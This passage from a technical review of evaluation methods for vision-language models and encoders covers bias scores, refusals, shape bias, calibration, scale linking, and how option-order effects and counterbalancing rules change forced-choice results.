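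The difference on exam questions, 0.9 against 1.7, is harder to interpret because the score there is a spread of accuracies. Models with higher general ability had much smaller spreads, with correlations of −0.81 for gender and −0.84 for race. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room for a gap. Near-random answers can also make bias look misleadingly low, and Hirota and colleagues left out three LLaVA models for this reason. On the pronoun test, by contrast, a weak model shows the largest gap, because a lean towards "his" makes it right more often about men, while a lean towards option A in an exam helps every user equally.

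It is unclear why the proprietary models write less stereotyped stories. Safety training is a possible explanation, although Gemma 3 has had some and often scores worse than open models without it. Hirota and Boone's team suggest that continuous monitoring and updates after release may help, which is plausible but untested. The new tasks also measure whether a model treats users differently, whereas the old ones measure how it judges a person in a picture.

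The cause of a low score may not matter to someone who deploys a system. A captioning tool that correctly identifies the gender of 99% of men and 96% of women misgenders far fewer women than one that does so for 71% and 48%, even if both have the same lean. Refusals are also part of how the product behaves, so the observed gap is the right number for this purpose.

This reply is sound for the task that the evaluator tested, provided that refusals are about equally frequent for each group, but it doesn't extend to other tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused nearly all the direct questions about people, but its gender score on stories was 21.6, close to the open model LLaVA-OneVision's 21.4. Hirota and Boone's team found only weak correlations between their three tasks, from −0.11 to 0.21. A company building a story-writing product therefore can't rely on a low score that a model got by declining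 to judge photographs.

Encoders can't decline a request. A search with CLIP returns its top ten pictures even if none of them fits. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) describes a related problem in a visual encoder that highlights the part of a picture matching a text. Its softmax has to put its weight somewhere, even when the text describes something a photograph can't show. The only sign of uncertainty is a flatter highlight, which was no better than chance at separating prompts the model should follow from those it should decline. The highlight was more concentrated when the object in the text was missing from the picture than when the model pointed at people who were there. Comparing such a model with one that can refuse means comparing a biased answer from the first with no answer from the second.

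### Shape and texture

Bias scores need not concern social groups. Vision researchers have long studied whether models recognise objects by shape or by surface texture, using pictures that combine the two, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested encoders and generative models on 1,200 such pictures, with 16 classes to choose from. The score is

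$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}$$

The bias score is 96% for people, 22% for a conventional classifier (ResNet-50) and about 60% for CLIP. The generative models that could do both of the study's tasks averaged 61.6% when choosing from a list and 63.9% when writing captions.

This score suits comparisons across model types better than most because it is a share of decisions for every model and excludes answers that match neither cue. Gavrikov and Lukasik's team also compared generative models with the encoders they use to process pictures, which comes close to testing one model in two ways. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points. Of the 11 generative models, five had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. *Steering What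 VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the team, summarizes this work as showing that generative models are more shape-biased than their encoders, but the individual results are less clear.

The wording of the question had a larger effect than the type of model. Gavrikov and Lukasik's team moved the shape bias of one generative model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% by rewording the prompt, with little effect on its accuracy. A generative model's score is therefore always specific to the prompt used. An encoder takes no instructions, so the only wording that can affect its score is the class names and any caption template around them.

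Refusals can also change the shape bias if a model refuses shape and texture cases at different rates. GPT-4V declined to answer 131 of 1,280 questions, while the other models declined fewer than 1%. Gavrikov and colleagues note that refusals don't affect the shape bias, since the formula leaves them out, but this holds only if the two rates are equal. A model that would give 60 shape answers and 40 texture answers has a shape bias of 60%. If it declines 20 of the texture cases, perhaps because the odd surfaces confuse it, its shape bias rises to 75%.

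The 2026 paper extends the method to seven conflicts, including one between an object and a word printed over it. People name the object 67.5% of the time. Qwen3.5 models range from 29.4% to 96.5%, so no single score could represent the family, let alone generative models in general. Qwen3.5-9B named the object in 88% of cases, but when prompted to go by the text, it named the printed word in 98.5%.

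Gavrikov, Uselis and their colleagues add a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the conflicting cues in each picture. A model that chooses the left half of a picture 53% of the time may be nearly undecided every time, or it may be certain every time but choose different sides for different pictures. Evaluators need the token probabilities to tell these cases apart, so they can't do this for many proprietary models.

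### Embedding scores and behaviour in use

Embedding-association scores would be more useful for comparing model types if they predicted what a model does in practice, but early evidence from text models was discouraging. Researchers call these scores intrinsic measures because they describe the model's vectors, while extrinsic measures describe its results on a task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared the two kinds of measure for English and Spanish word embeddings on two tasks, detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to, and found that they did not correlate.

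The agreement looks much better for encoders used for search without further training. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, 2025) took 1,000 face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and white men. Some of the images were blends of several photographs. For each face, they computed an effect size from its similarity to 25 very positive and 25 very negative words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 words that best matched the face and averaged how positive people had rated those words. Across 114 analyses of this kind, including some that start from text and retrieve pictures, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.83.

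Both measures are calculated from cosines between the same face and words from the same list, so a high correlation is expected. Ghate and Charlesworth's team argue that it isn't automatic, since its strength varied between groups and was lower for underrepresented ones. But the correlations compare faces within one model. They show that a face with a more negative effect size retrieves more negative words, but they don't show that a model with larger effect sizes treats people worse than another model does. The link may also weaken when developers fine-tune a model for a particular task. Ghate and colleagues cite earlier studies of fine-tuned models in which intrinsic and extrinsic bias were not consistently correlated.

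These results also do not carry over to generative models. A generative model may use CLIP's vectors to process a picture, but the shape-bias results show that its decisions can differ from its encoder's in either direction. BLIP-2 would allow a direct test for social bias, because Ghate and Charlesworth's team count it among the encoder-based models and Hall's team scored it as a captioning model. An evaluator could compute its effect sizes and pronoun gaps on the same photographs and check whether they agree.

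Effect sizes also tend to rise with ability. In the study of 131 CLIP models, those that did better on 35 standard tasks tended to associate flowers more strongly with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness ($r=0.56$). The correlation was 0.78 for musical instruments and weapons. These associations are harmless, and learning them is part of learning what words and pictures mean. Better models also tended to associate men more strongly with pleasant things, whereas the human stereotype that Ghate and colleagues used as their reference favours women. An encoder with a larger effect size may therefore have learned more prejudice or simply more from its training data.

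## What calibration can and cannot repair

Researchers often suggest calibration when two models' scores don't match. The word can mean making a model's confidence match its accuracy, correcting its tendency to favor certain answers, or rescaling different scores to a shared numerical range. These operations solve different problems, and some papers test more than one under the same name.

### Matching confidence to accuracy

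A model is calibrated, in the statistical sense, if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by the same number $T$ before the softmax, on top of any temperature the model learned in training. The evaluator picks the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled items. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident.

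Changing the multiplier that CLIP applies to its cosines before the softmax changes the probabilities but not the order of the options, so the model's choice and its accuracy stay the same. Suppose the cosine between a photograph and "a doctor" is 0.03 higher than the cosine for "a nurse". The softmax gives "a doctor" 95% if the multiplier is 100 and 57% if it is 10. A bias score that counts choices includes this photograph as "doctor" both times, while one that averages probabilities uses 95% or 57%.

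Temperature scaling works well for calibration. Tu and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, CLIP models not trained on the task were better calibrated than other models, even on unfamiliar kinds of image. According to *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, the best $T$ for a given CLIP model is about the same across prompts and datasets but differs between models. It was around 1.55 for one combination of architecture and training data and 1.35 for another. These values would lower the 95% above to 87% and 90%, respectively.

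Bias tests often have no right answers to fit $T$ to. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, in *Ask Me Again Differently*, ask models about 100 personality traits for 5,010 photographs of people, and average the probability of "Yes" for each social group. No label says whether a stranger in a photograph is selfish, so an evaluator would have to borrow a temperature from another task. An invented example with two photographs per group shows that the choice can reverse the result:

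| | Log-odds of "yes" | Mean probability, $T=1$ | Mean probability, $T=2$ | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 100% |
| Group B | 4 and −2 | 55% | 57% | 50% |

Probability-based bias scores therefore depend on the temperature, while choice-based scores don't if the model always gives its most probable answer. But many interfaces draw answers at random according to their probabilities. The share of "yes" answers then approaches the mean probability of "yes", so choice-based scores depend on the temperature too.

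### Removing a lean towards one answer

Temperature scaling can't correct a response bias, because a model that answers "yes" too often will answer "yes" just as often afterwards. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed contextual calibration to correct this bias and tested it on the text model GPT-3. They showed GPT-3 one film review labelled "Negative" and one labelled "Positive", then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

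The correction divides each answer's probability by the probability that answer received for the empty input. If GPT-3 gives a real review 60% "Positive", the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". Zhao and colleagues compare this to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish it from matching confidence to accuracy. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points.

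The method relies on the empty input being neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a failure on tasks where the model predicts whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", they are identical, so it is reasonable to predict that one follows from the other. The method then corrects for a lean that the model doesn't have on real items. *Batch Calibration* avoids this by estimating the lean from a batch of real items.

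Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) take a similar approach in *RBCorr*, using 100 held-out questions chosen so that each option is correct equally often. They average the log probability of each option over these questions, then subtract that average from the option's score on every other question. They tested this only on text questions, but the same arithmetic works for "yes" and "no" answers about images.

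The correction can change which model looks better. On yes-no arithmetic questions, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% and the version trained to follow instructions scored 78.8%. After the correction, the base version led, 86.6% to 84.6%. On a reading test, the instruction-trained version's lead fell from 28 points to about 1. Contextual calibration also helped on these two tests, but on the four-option exam MMLU it lowered the base version's score by 9.5 to 14 points, depending on the subject area.

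Corrections also rarely transfer between models, prompts or datasets. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied one model's correction to another model of the same family, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. The success rate was the same between prompts and 22% between datasets. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the lean separately for each combination of model, prompt and dataset.

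Correcting with averages also assumes that each answer is right equally often. If "no" is correct for 90% of the items in a batch, a good model should favour "no", and forcing its averages to be equal would introduce errors. Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this by using a balanced calibration set, but that requires labels.

### Thresholds and held-out data

With two possible answers, contextual calibration amounts to moving a threshold. In the film example, GPT-3 has to give "Positive" a probability above 61.8%, instead of 50%, for that to count as its answer. An evaluator with labelled data can also choose the threshold directly. For one GPT-3 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 68% would give 94% accuracy. They present this as the best possible threshold, which they could identify only from the correct answers.

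Reporting the accuracy at a threshold chosen on the test items themselves would overstate the model's ability. Suppose a model's scores contain no information, and the test has 50 items whose answer is "yes" and 50 whose answer is "no". If the evaluator tries every threshold and keeps the best, the expected accuracy is about 56%. With 1,000 items, it is still about 52%. A correction with several adjustable numbers can inflate accuracy more, and comparing a tuned model with an untuned one then makes the tuned model look better than it is relative to the other.

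The remedy is to choose the threshold on some items and measure accuracy on others. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tests batch calibration on language models that flag harmful text, but it estimates the lean from the entire test set. The estimate doesn't use the correct answers, so the danger is smaller, but the correction still relies on information about the test set that wouldn't be available in normal use. The paper also evaluates temperature scaling and both lean corrections by how well confidence matches accuracy, which can't show whether a correction improved the model's choices.

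### CLIP's preferred prepositions

Average accuracy can hide a strong lean when errors on one answer offset successes on another. For example, CLIP B/32 prefers "on" to "under" in What's Up, the test of simple spatial relations. Delisle and Perona found the same pattern for two other pairs of prepositions. The last column below estimates CLIP's accuracy without the lean, using the normal model that separated lean from ability in the pronoun tests.

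| Prepositions | Right on the first | Right on the second | Average | Estimate without the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on / under | 92.2% | 22.3% | 57.3% | 63% |
| left of / right of | 90.7% | 11.2% | 51.0% | 52% |
| in front of / behind | 80.4% | 10.8% | 45.6% | 42% |

An evaluator could remove the lean by subtracting each preposition's average cosine over a balanced set of photographs. This should help a little with "on" and "under". For the other two pairs, CLIP would choose each preposition about equally often, but its choices would be no better than guesses. Its cosines contain almost no information about left and right, and subtracting an average can't add any.

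The information may still exist elsewhere in the encoder. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) reports that ten dual encoders average 51.7% on left and right with their normal similarity scores. The same encoders average 87.4% when a different scoring procedure receives the two objects and the relation as separate inputs, and 62.8% when a parser has to extract those inputs from a sentence. So an encoder that scores near 50% may still be able to tell left from right, but recovering that ability takes a new scoring function, which calibration doesn't provide.

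*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, also scores models on pairs and sets of photographs of the same objects. All the models it tested did very poorly on this measure. Like Winoground's group score, paired scoring reveals a model's tendency to favor certain answers without any correction, so it also works for models that return only text.

### Correcting for likely captions

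Caption likelihood has a lean of its own, towards common wording. Lin and colleagues correct it by dividing by a power of the text-only likelihood:

$$\text{score}(t,v)=\frac{P(t\mid v)}{P(t)^{\alpha}}$$

Lin and colleagues estimate $P(t)$ by giving the model the caption with one to three images of random noise. The score is the plain likelihood when $\alpha=0$, and it measures how much more likely the photograph makes the caption when $\alpha=1$. They show that $\alpha=0$ is the best choice if captions are as common in the test as in the training data, and $\alpha=1$ if all test captions are equally common. Both results assume that the model's probabilities are accurate and that a caption goes with the same kinds of image in training and in the test.

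One of their examples has the true caption "people are posing in a kitchen" and the false but more common "people are cooking in a kitchen". Suppose the mean log-likelihoods are −1.5 for posing and −1.4 for cooking with the photograph, and −2.2 and −1.8 with noise. Cooking has the higher plain likelihood. With $\alpha=1$, the scores are −1.5 + 2.2 = 0.7 for posing and −1.4 + 1.8 = 0.4 for cooking, so the true caption scores higher. Any $\alpha$ above 0.25 gives the right answer here.

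The table shows BLIP's accuracy with its match head and with caption likelihood:

| Test | Match head | Likelihood, $\alpha=0$ | Likelihood, $\alpha=1$ | Likelihood, tuned $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, scrambled captions | 51.3% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.5% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 81.3% | 91.0% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| Winoground, text score | 35.5% | 27.5% | 33.7% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet | 37.4% | 18.6% | 36.2% | 40.0% |

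On ARO, the full correction drops likelihood from 48 points above the match head to 7 points below it, and also below CLIP's 60%. On Winoground and ImageNet, tuning moves likelihood from well behind the match head to slightly ahead, although the lead on Winoground is within the margin of error. No single $\alpha$ suits every test, as the best value was about 0.86 on Winoground and 0.67 on ImageNet.

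Lin and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for Winoground on half the items, tested it on the other half, and repeated this ten times with different splits. This avoids the inflation described above, but tuning still adjusts the model's scores to the way the benchmark's false captions were written, and CLIP's scores are not adjusted in this way. On EqBen, a benchmark scored like Winoground, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 both had a group score of 21.4% before any correction. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, LLaVA-1.5 reached 29.3%, which is a more convincing lead than one that depends on tuning.

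The correction can't help a model choose between images, because $P(t)$ is the same for every image when the caption is fixed. LLaVA-1.5's image score on Winoground stayed at 37.0%, while its text score rose from 36.3% to 44.3%. *MASS* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same correction, with a black image instead of noise. In its image search test, the generative model OFA ranked the right photograph first for 38.0% of captions when scored by raw likelihood and 55.6% with the correction. Subtracting the text-only term can't have caused that rise. In the paper's formulas, the raw score averages token probabilities but the corrected score averages their logarithms, which can change the order of the photographs.

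Chung and colleagues also removed gendered words from the captions and measured how unevenly the top search result showed men and women. OFA's bias score was 13.2 with its matching score, 8.2 with raw likelihood and 9.2 with the corrected likelihood. CLIP's was 8.8, so whether OFA looks more or less biased than CLIP depends on how the evaluator scores OFA.

### Leans that a bias test should keep

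A lean towards one answer, such as "yes", is a nuisance in an accuracy test but may be what the evaluator wants to measure in a bias test. If an evaluator subtracted the average scores of "his" and "her" before a pronoun test, most of the gap between men and women would disappear from the results, but the model would be as biased as before for anyone who used it without the correction.

Removing a lean toward "yes" or "no" that is the same for every group is easier to justify, but it can make a bias score larger. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its evidence for "yes" is above zero, and that evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2.0 for photographs of men and 1.7 for photographs of women. The model answers "yes" to 97.7% of questions about men and 95.5% of those about women, a gap of about 2 points. Shifting the threshold so that the overall rate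 is 50% changes these rates to 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points. The 2-point gap describes the model as it is used, but the 12-point gap is better for comparing how strongly the group affects different models, because the model's general tendency to answer "yes" no longer masks the effect.

### A common range

In a third sense, calibration means putting scores on the same range. PairBench (Feizi and colleagues), which tests models as judges of similarity, fits the encoders' cosine similarities to the 1-to-10 range of the written ratings and rounds them to whole numbers.

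The rescaled score depends on which cosines the evaluator maps to 1 and 10. If a cosine of −1 maps to 1 and a cosine of 1 maps to 10, cosines of 0.90 and 0.95 both round to 10. If the range starts at a cosine of 0.5 instead, they round to 8 and 9. Neither mapping makes an encoder's 8 equivalent to GPT-4o's 8, just as marking history and mathematics on the same scale doesn't make a 7 in one equal to a 7 in the other.

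PairBench's main metric ignores the size of the scores, so only the rounding affects it. Another of its metrics, smoothness, measures how widely a model spreads its scores over the range. An evaluator could raise an encoder's smoothness just by stretching its cosine scores. A bias score that subtracts one group's average rating from another's would have the same weakness.

### What linking two scales requires

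Test makers have long had to compare pupils who sat different versions of an exam. They usually put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both versions. If two groups do equally well on the anchors but one scores lower on the rest, its version was probably harder, and the test makers can adjust for that.

The adjustment is valid only if both versions measure the same ability and pupils of equal ability have the same chance of answering each anchor correctly, whichever group they belong to. The second condition is called measurement invariance. A history question that depends on one town's newspaper would violate it, because pupils from that town would have an advantage unrelated to their knowledge of history.

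The same question can differ in difficulty when scored by cosine and by likelihood, and the difference isn't constant, so the items that all models in a benchmark share can't be assumed to be anchors. Switching BLIP from the match head to plain likelihood adds 48 points on ARO but subtracts 19 on ImageNet, so a conversion fitted to one test would be badly wrong on the other.

Models that can be scored with two different functions could serve as anchors instead, but changing the function doesn't affect their scores equally either. On SAGE's nouns, switching from the probability of "yes" to written ratings lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 2 points and Gemma3-12B's by 17. A conversion based on GPT-4.1-mini would therefore greatly overestimate how well Gemma does with written ratings. Linking might still work for a narrow set of items if many models could be scored both ways and their scores all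 shifted by similar amounts, but the available results don't show such a pattern.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Even if two scores measure the same thing, their units can affect the conclusion. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) makes this point about psychology experiments that measure the probability of a correct response. Researchers usually want to study something that underlies that probability, such as memory. Unless they specify how the two are related, they can't interpret certain results, especially interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. A gender gap that is larger for one model than for another is an interaction.

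Some interactions disappear under an increasing transformation of the scores, such as a change from percentages to log-odds. With two models and two groups, some increasing transformation can always remove the interaction if both models do better on the same group and one model does better on both groups. In VisoGender's pictures of two people of different genders, CLIP was right for roughly 19% of men and 54% of women, and GIT for 25% and 72%. GIT's gap is 12 points larger, but some increasing transformation would make the gaps equal. GIT's gap is still larger on the normal scale used for the pronoun tests, but that conclusion depends on accepting that scale.

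BLIP-2 was right for about 65% of men and 56% of women in the same pictures, whereas CLIP did better on women. No increasing transformation can remove this reversal. A reversal larger than the sampling error is much stronger evidence than a difference in the size of two gaps. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* adds that removable interactions can arise whenever a scale has a floor or a ceiling, as accuracy does at 0% and 100%.

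Across model types, even a reversal may come from the scoring function, since cosines and likelihoods can rank the same captions differently.

### Corrections that need token probabilities

Most of these repairs are unavailable for a model that returns only text.

| Correction | What the evaluator needs | Can it change the answer? | Possible with text only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | scores for the options, labelled items | no | no |
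| Contextual calibration | option probabilities for an empty input | yes | no |
| Subtracting average log probabilities | option probabilities, balanced items | yes | no |
| Dividing by text-only likelihood | the probability of every token in each caption | yes | no |
| Moving a threshold | any numerical score, labelled items | yes | with written ratings |
| Rescaling to a common range | any numerical score | only if rounding creates ties | with written ratings |

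Zhao and colleagues could correct GPT-3 in 2021 because OpenAI's interface returned the model's token probabilities. The interface didn't return them for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in SAGE. For GPT-4.1-mini, it returns probabilities for 20 candidate tokens at each step. These are normally enough to correct a lean towards "yes" or "no", but not to score a whole caption, because the caption's next word may not be among the 20.

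If the interface draws answers at random, an evaluator can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. But even with 100 repetitions per question, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a large benchmark would become very expensive. Sending a blank image is cheaper and can show whether the model prefers one answer, but without probabilities the evaluator can't subtract that preference from the answers to real questions.

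Correcting only the open models would give them an advantage unrelated to their visual ability. The base Llama model gained 12 points on arithmetic from such a correction, while a proprietary model with the same answer bias would have kept its original score. If evaluators publish both corrected and uncorrected scores for the open models, readers can compare the proprietary models' scores with the uncorrected ones.

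## Forced-choice prompts as a common task

Evaluators who can't use token probabilities to correct a response bias can instead ask the model to choose between captions. Forced choice needs only a text answer, so it works with any generative model. Evaluators can give a dual encoder the same captions and take the one with the highest cosine similarity to the image. Forced choice also stops a model from answering "yes" to every caption, because it has to pick one.

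Bias researchers also hope that forced-choice prompts will reduce refusals. To discourage models from declining or hedging, *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) tells them that there is no correct answer and asks which of two descriptions, such as "wealthy" or "poor", is closer.

### Option order

Forced-choice prompts introduce their own error because the order of the options can affect a model's answer. Delisle and Perona gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a caption and two nearly identical CompoSET images. The model chose the correct image 76.5% of the time when that image came first and 30.0% when it came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 was biased towards the second option. An evaluator who always put the correct image first would have overestimated Gemini's accuracy and underestimated Haiku's.

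Swapping the images doesn't change an encoder's cosines, but it can change a generative model's answer. Only the generative models can lose points to the order, so the task is not the same for both kinds of model even when the options are. Under the normal model from the pronoun tests, Gemini's two figures correspond to a lean of about 0.6 standard deviations towards the first image. Without the lean it would be right about 54% of the time, so the order effect lowers its accuracy very little. A more capable model would lose more. The same lean would lower the average over both orders from 84% to 80% for a generative model, while an encoder with equally good evidence would stay at 84%.

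The effect also varies between benchmarks. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked six open models which of two AI-generated graphic designs was better on criteria such as typography, and compared the answers with the majority vote of five professional designers. When they swapped the two images, the models often chose the same letter, even though it now stood for the other image. Gemma-3-27B did this for 44% of the pairs and Kimi-VL-A3B for 87%. The rates tended to be highest on abstract criteria such as colour harmony and lowest on overall preference.

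Zhu and Hirsch's team calls this share the position-bias rate, but it also includes random inconsistency. A model that answered at random would keep the same letter half the time. Kimi's 87% must therefore come largely from a preference for one position, while Gemma's 44% could be mostly noise.

A third study, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found almost no order effect. The researchers edited the faces in 48 photographs to produce ten combinations of race and gender, leaving the clothes and background unchanged. They showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, seemed better educated or would be more comfortable to approach. Over both orders, the models picked the first image 51.1% of the time, with a 95% interval of 44% to 58%, so a lean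 of several points is still possible.

Distinguishing position bias from a preference for certain people requires running both image orders. The models chose the first image 70.0% of the time in one order and 32.2% in the other. An evaluator who had run only the first of these orders might have reported a strong position bias, even though the models mostly chose the same people in both.

The studies probably differ because some posed clearer choices than others, and a model's lean toward one position affects its answers most when the evidence is nearly balanced. CompoSET's images differ by one small edit, and designers often disagreed about the designs in TASTE. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's income judgements were nearly unanimous for most pairs of groups. An evaluator can't assume that a model with a small order effect on one benchmark will have a small one on another.

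### Counterbalancing rules

Asking each question in both orders produces two answers, and evaluators combine them in different ways. Delisle and Perona average them. A stricter rule counts a question as correct only if both answers are right. Chen and colleagues drop the pair if the answers differ.

Suppose a model always picks the first option. It is right when the correct option comes first and wrong when it comes second, so it gets 50% under averaging and 0% under the strict rule, and the third rule leaves it with no answers.

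| Model, two options | Average of both orders | Right in both orders | Right among consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 50% | 0% | no answers left |
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Encoder whose scores carry no information | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing images | 53% | 6.5% to 30% | at least 56% |

Gemini's row contains ranges because the two published percentages don't show how often it answered the same question correctly in both orders. The first three rows describe models whose answers are unrelated to the correct ones, and averaging is the only scoring rule that gives all three the same score. Under the strict rule, which requires a correct answer in both orders, an uninformative encoder scores 50% because it gives the same answer in either order, while a generative model that guesses scores 25%.

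TASTE shows how much the rule can matter. Zhu and Hirsch's team give half a point for inconsistent answers, which is the same as averaging. Subtracting those half points from the published scores gives the strict scores:

| Judge | Same letter after the swap | Average of both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 87% | 50.9% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78% | 53.0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 53.9% | 20% |
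| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% | 53.6% | 30% |
| HPSv2.1 | none | 54.3% | 54% |

HPSv2.1, a scorer trained on people's choices between generated images, scores each image separately, so it needs no order correction. It leads Qwen3-VL-8B by 0.4 points under averaging and by 34 under the strict rule. The three Qwen models are also level under averaging, but under the strict rule the largest scores twice as high as the smallest. Averaging is the better measure of a model's knowledge, and only averaging gives both kinds of scorer the same expected score for random guessing. Someone who plans to ask each question once and needs the same answer every time may care more about the strict score.

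Dropping inconsistent pairs makes the remaining answers look more accurate, or more biased, than the full set, because the pairs that remain are the ones where the evidence outweighed the model's lean toward one position. In TASTE, Kimi agreed with the designers on 66% of its consistent verdicts and Gemma on 55%. Zhu and Hirsch's team take this to mean that the models with more position bias also perceive more when they commit to an answer, but selection accounts for part of the pattern. Under the normal model, if two judges had leans as strong as Kimi's and Gemma's rates suggest, and both would be right 54% of the time without a lean, they would be right on about 60% and 56% of their consistent verdicts.

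Averaging gives each comparison 0, 1/2 or 1, but the group score is pass or fail, so someone must decide whether a half counts as a pass. If it did, a model that always chose the first option would pass every item, and Gemini would have passed at least 53% of CompoSET's items when choosing images. Its published score for choosing images is 16.0%, so a half probably counted as a fail. A guesser would then need eight correct answers to pass an item, a chance of 1 in 256, and Gemini's group score of 12.0% would be much better than guessing.

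With more than two options, the evaluator can rotate them so that each appears once in every position. A model that always picks the first of $m$ options then has an average accuracy of $1/m$ and never gets a question right in all $m$ orders. Rotation doesn't cancel every order effect, because most options keep the same neighbour. Using every possible order would solve this, but four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. For SAGE's 2,970 items with ten images each, rotation would take 29,700 requests per model. Rating each image alone would take the same number of requests, but each would contain one image instead of ten.

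Random order is cheaper. It cancels a lean on average over many questions, but it leaves individual answers wrong and adds noise.

### Letters and positions

A model may prefer the first option because of its position or because of the letter "a". Swapping the two descriptions can't separate these, since "a" normally comes first. Kolli and colleagues use four layouts:

| Layout | Shown first | Shown second |
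|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a) wealthy | (b) poor |
| 2 | (b) poor | (a) wealthy |
| 3 | (a) poor | (b) wealthy |
| 4 | (b) wealthy | (a) poor |

A model that picks whichever option is labeled "a" answers "wealthy" in layouts 1 and 2, while one that picks whichever option comes first does so in layouts 1 and 4. Averaging over layouts 1 and 3 alone would cancel both tendencies, so the other two layouts mainly help identify which tendency a model has.

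Each layout runs with three random seeds, which makes 12 prompts for each image and pair of descriptions. With 25 pairs and 15,726 images, the total is about 4.7 million prompts per model. All six models in the study are open. Delisle and Perona paid about $10 for some 4,800 requests to proprietary models, and at that rate the StylisticBias protocol would cost roughly $10,000 per model. Using fewer seeds is the obvious way to save, because Kolli and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.2, where a model will often give the same answer three times.

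None of these layouts corrects for a preference for particular words. A model that tends to answer "wealthy" rather than "poor" will choose it wherever it appears in the prompt, and an encoder can have a similar preference if the embedding of one description is closer to those of most photographs.

### How position can hide bias

A model that chooses answers by their position scores poorly on an accuracy test but looks fair on a bias test. StylisticBias, for example, starts from 500 generated faces and changes one feature at a time, such as the clothing. It scores each face by the share of the 12 answers that pick the favourable description, and measures bias as the change in that share when the feature changes. A model that always chose the first option would score 0.5 for every face, so its measured bias would be zero.

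A partial lean towards one option position also shrinks the measured bias, because averaging over both option orders cancels the direction of the lean while most answers can still depend on position. Suppose a model without a lean would call 62% of people in formal clothes wealthy and 38% of the same people in worn clothes, a gap of 24 points. With a strong lean, equal to 1.5 standard deviations of the model's evidence, the averaged gap falls to 8 points.

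This makes some low scores ambiguous. In StylisticBias, Qwen3-VL's score did not change in 80% of cases, compared with 53% for Pixtral. Qwen3-VL's judgements may be steadier, or it may choose answers by their position more often. Scores near 0 or 1 would point to steady judgements, while many scores near 0.5 would suggest that the model often chooses by position. Evaluators who publish a bias score from forced choices should therefore also publish the share of inconsistent answers.

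In a separate task in Chen and colleagues' study, models saw one portrait and chose a salary bracket from A to F. DeepSeek-VL2 often gave the same letter regardless of who was in the picture. Its answers for Asian faces differed from its overall answers by 0.02 on the study's scale, compared with 5.63 for GPT-5. Ranked by this difference alone, DeepSeek-VL2 would have looked far less biased than GPT-5. Chen's team treated its results as uninformative and left out its average gaps.

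### Written answers and missing answers

For an open model, the evaluator can read the probabilities of "a" and "b" instead of using written answers. Probabilities from two prompts, one with the options in each order, give a much finer value than twelve written answers, which can only measure the share choosing an option in steps of one twelfth.

Scoring by probabilities and scoring by text can disagree about whether the model answered. Suppose the model assigns 3% probability to "a", 2% to "b", and most of the rest to "I", the start of "I can't tell from a photograph". Comparing only the probabilities of the two letters gives a 60% preference for "a", but the written answer is a refusal. An evaluator who scores open models by probabilities and proprietary ones by text would therefore find refusals only among the proprietary models.

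Written answers need a parser, a program that turns the text into a choice. Chen and colleagues remove surrounding spaces, convert the output to capitals and accept it only if the result is a single A or B. Kolli and colleagues look for "(a)" or "(b)" and reject answers that contain both or neither. Zhu and Hirsch's team ask for the letter inside a block of JSON, a data format. If a model ignores the requested format, the parser can miss its answer even if the choice is clear to a human reader.

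The instructions can also change the choice. When Chen and colleagues asked for a short reason on the line after the letter, 14% of the salary answers and 18% of the education answers changed. The model wrote the letter before the reason, so the new wording of the request must have caused the changes. The distribution of answers hardly moved, which is reassuring for group averages but less so for comparisons of individual items.

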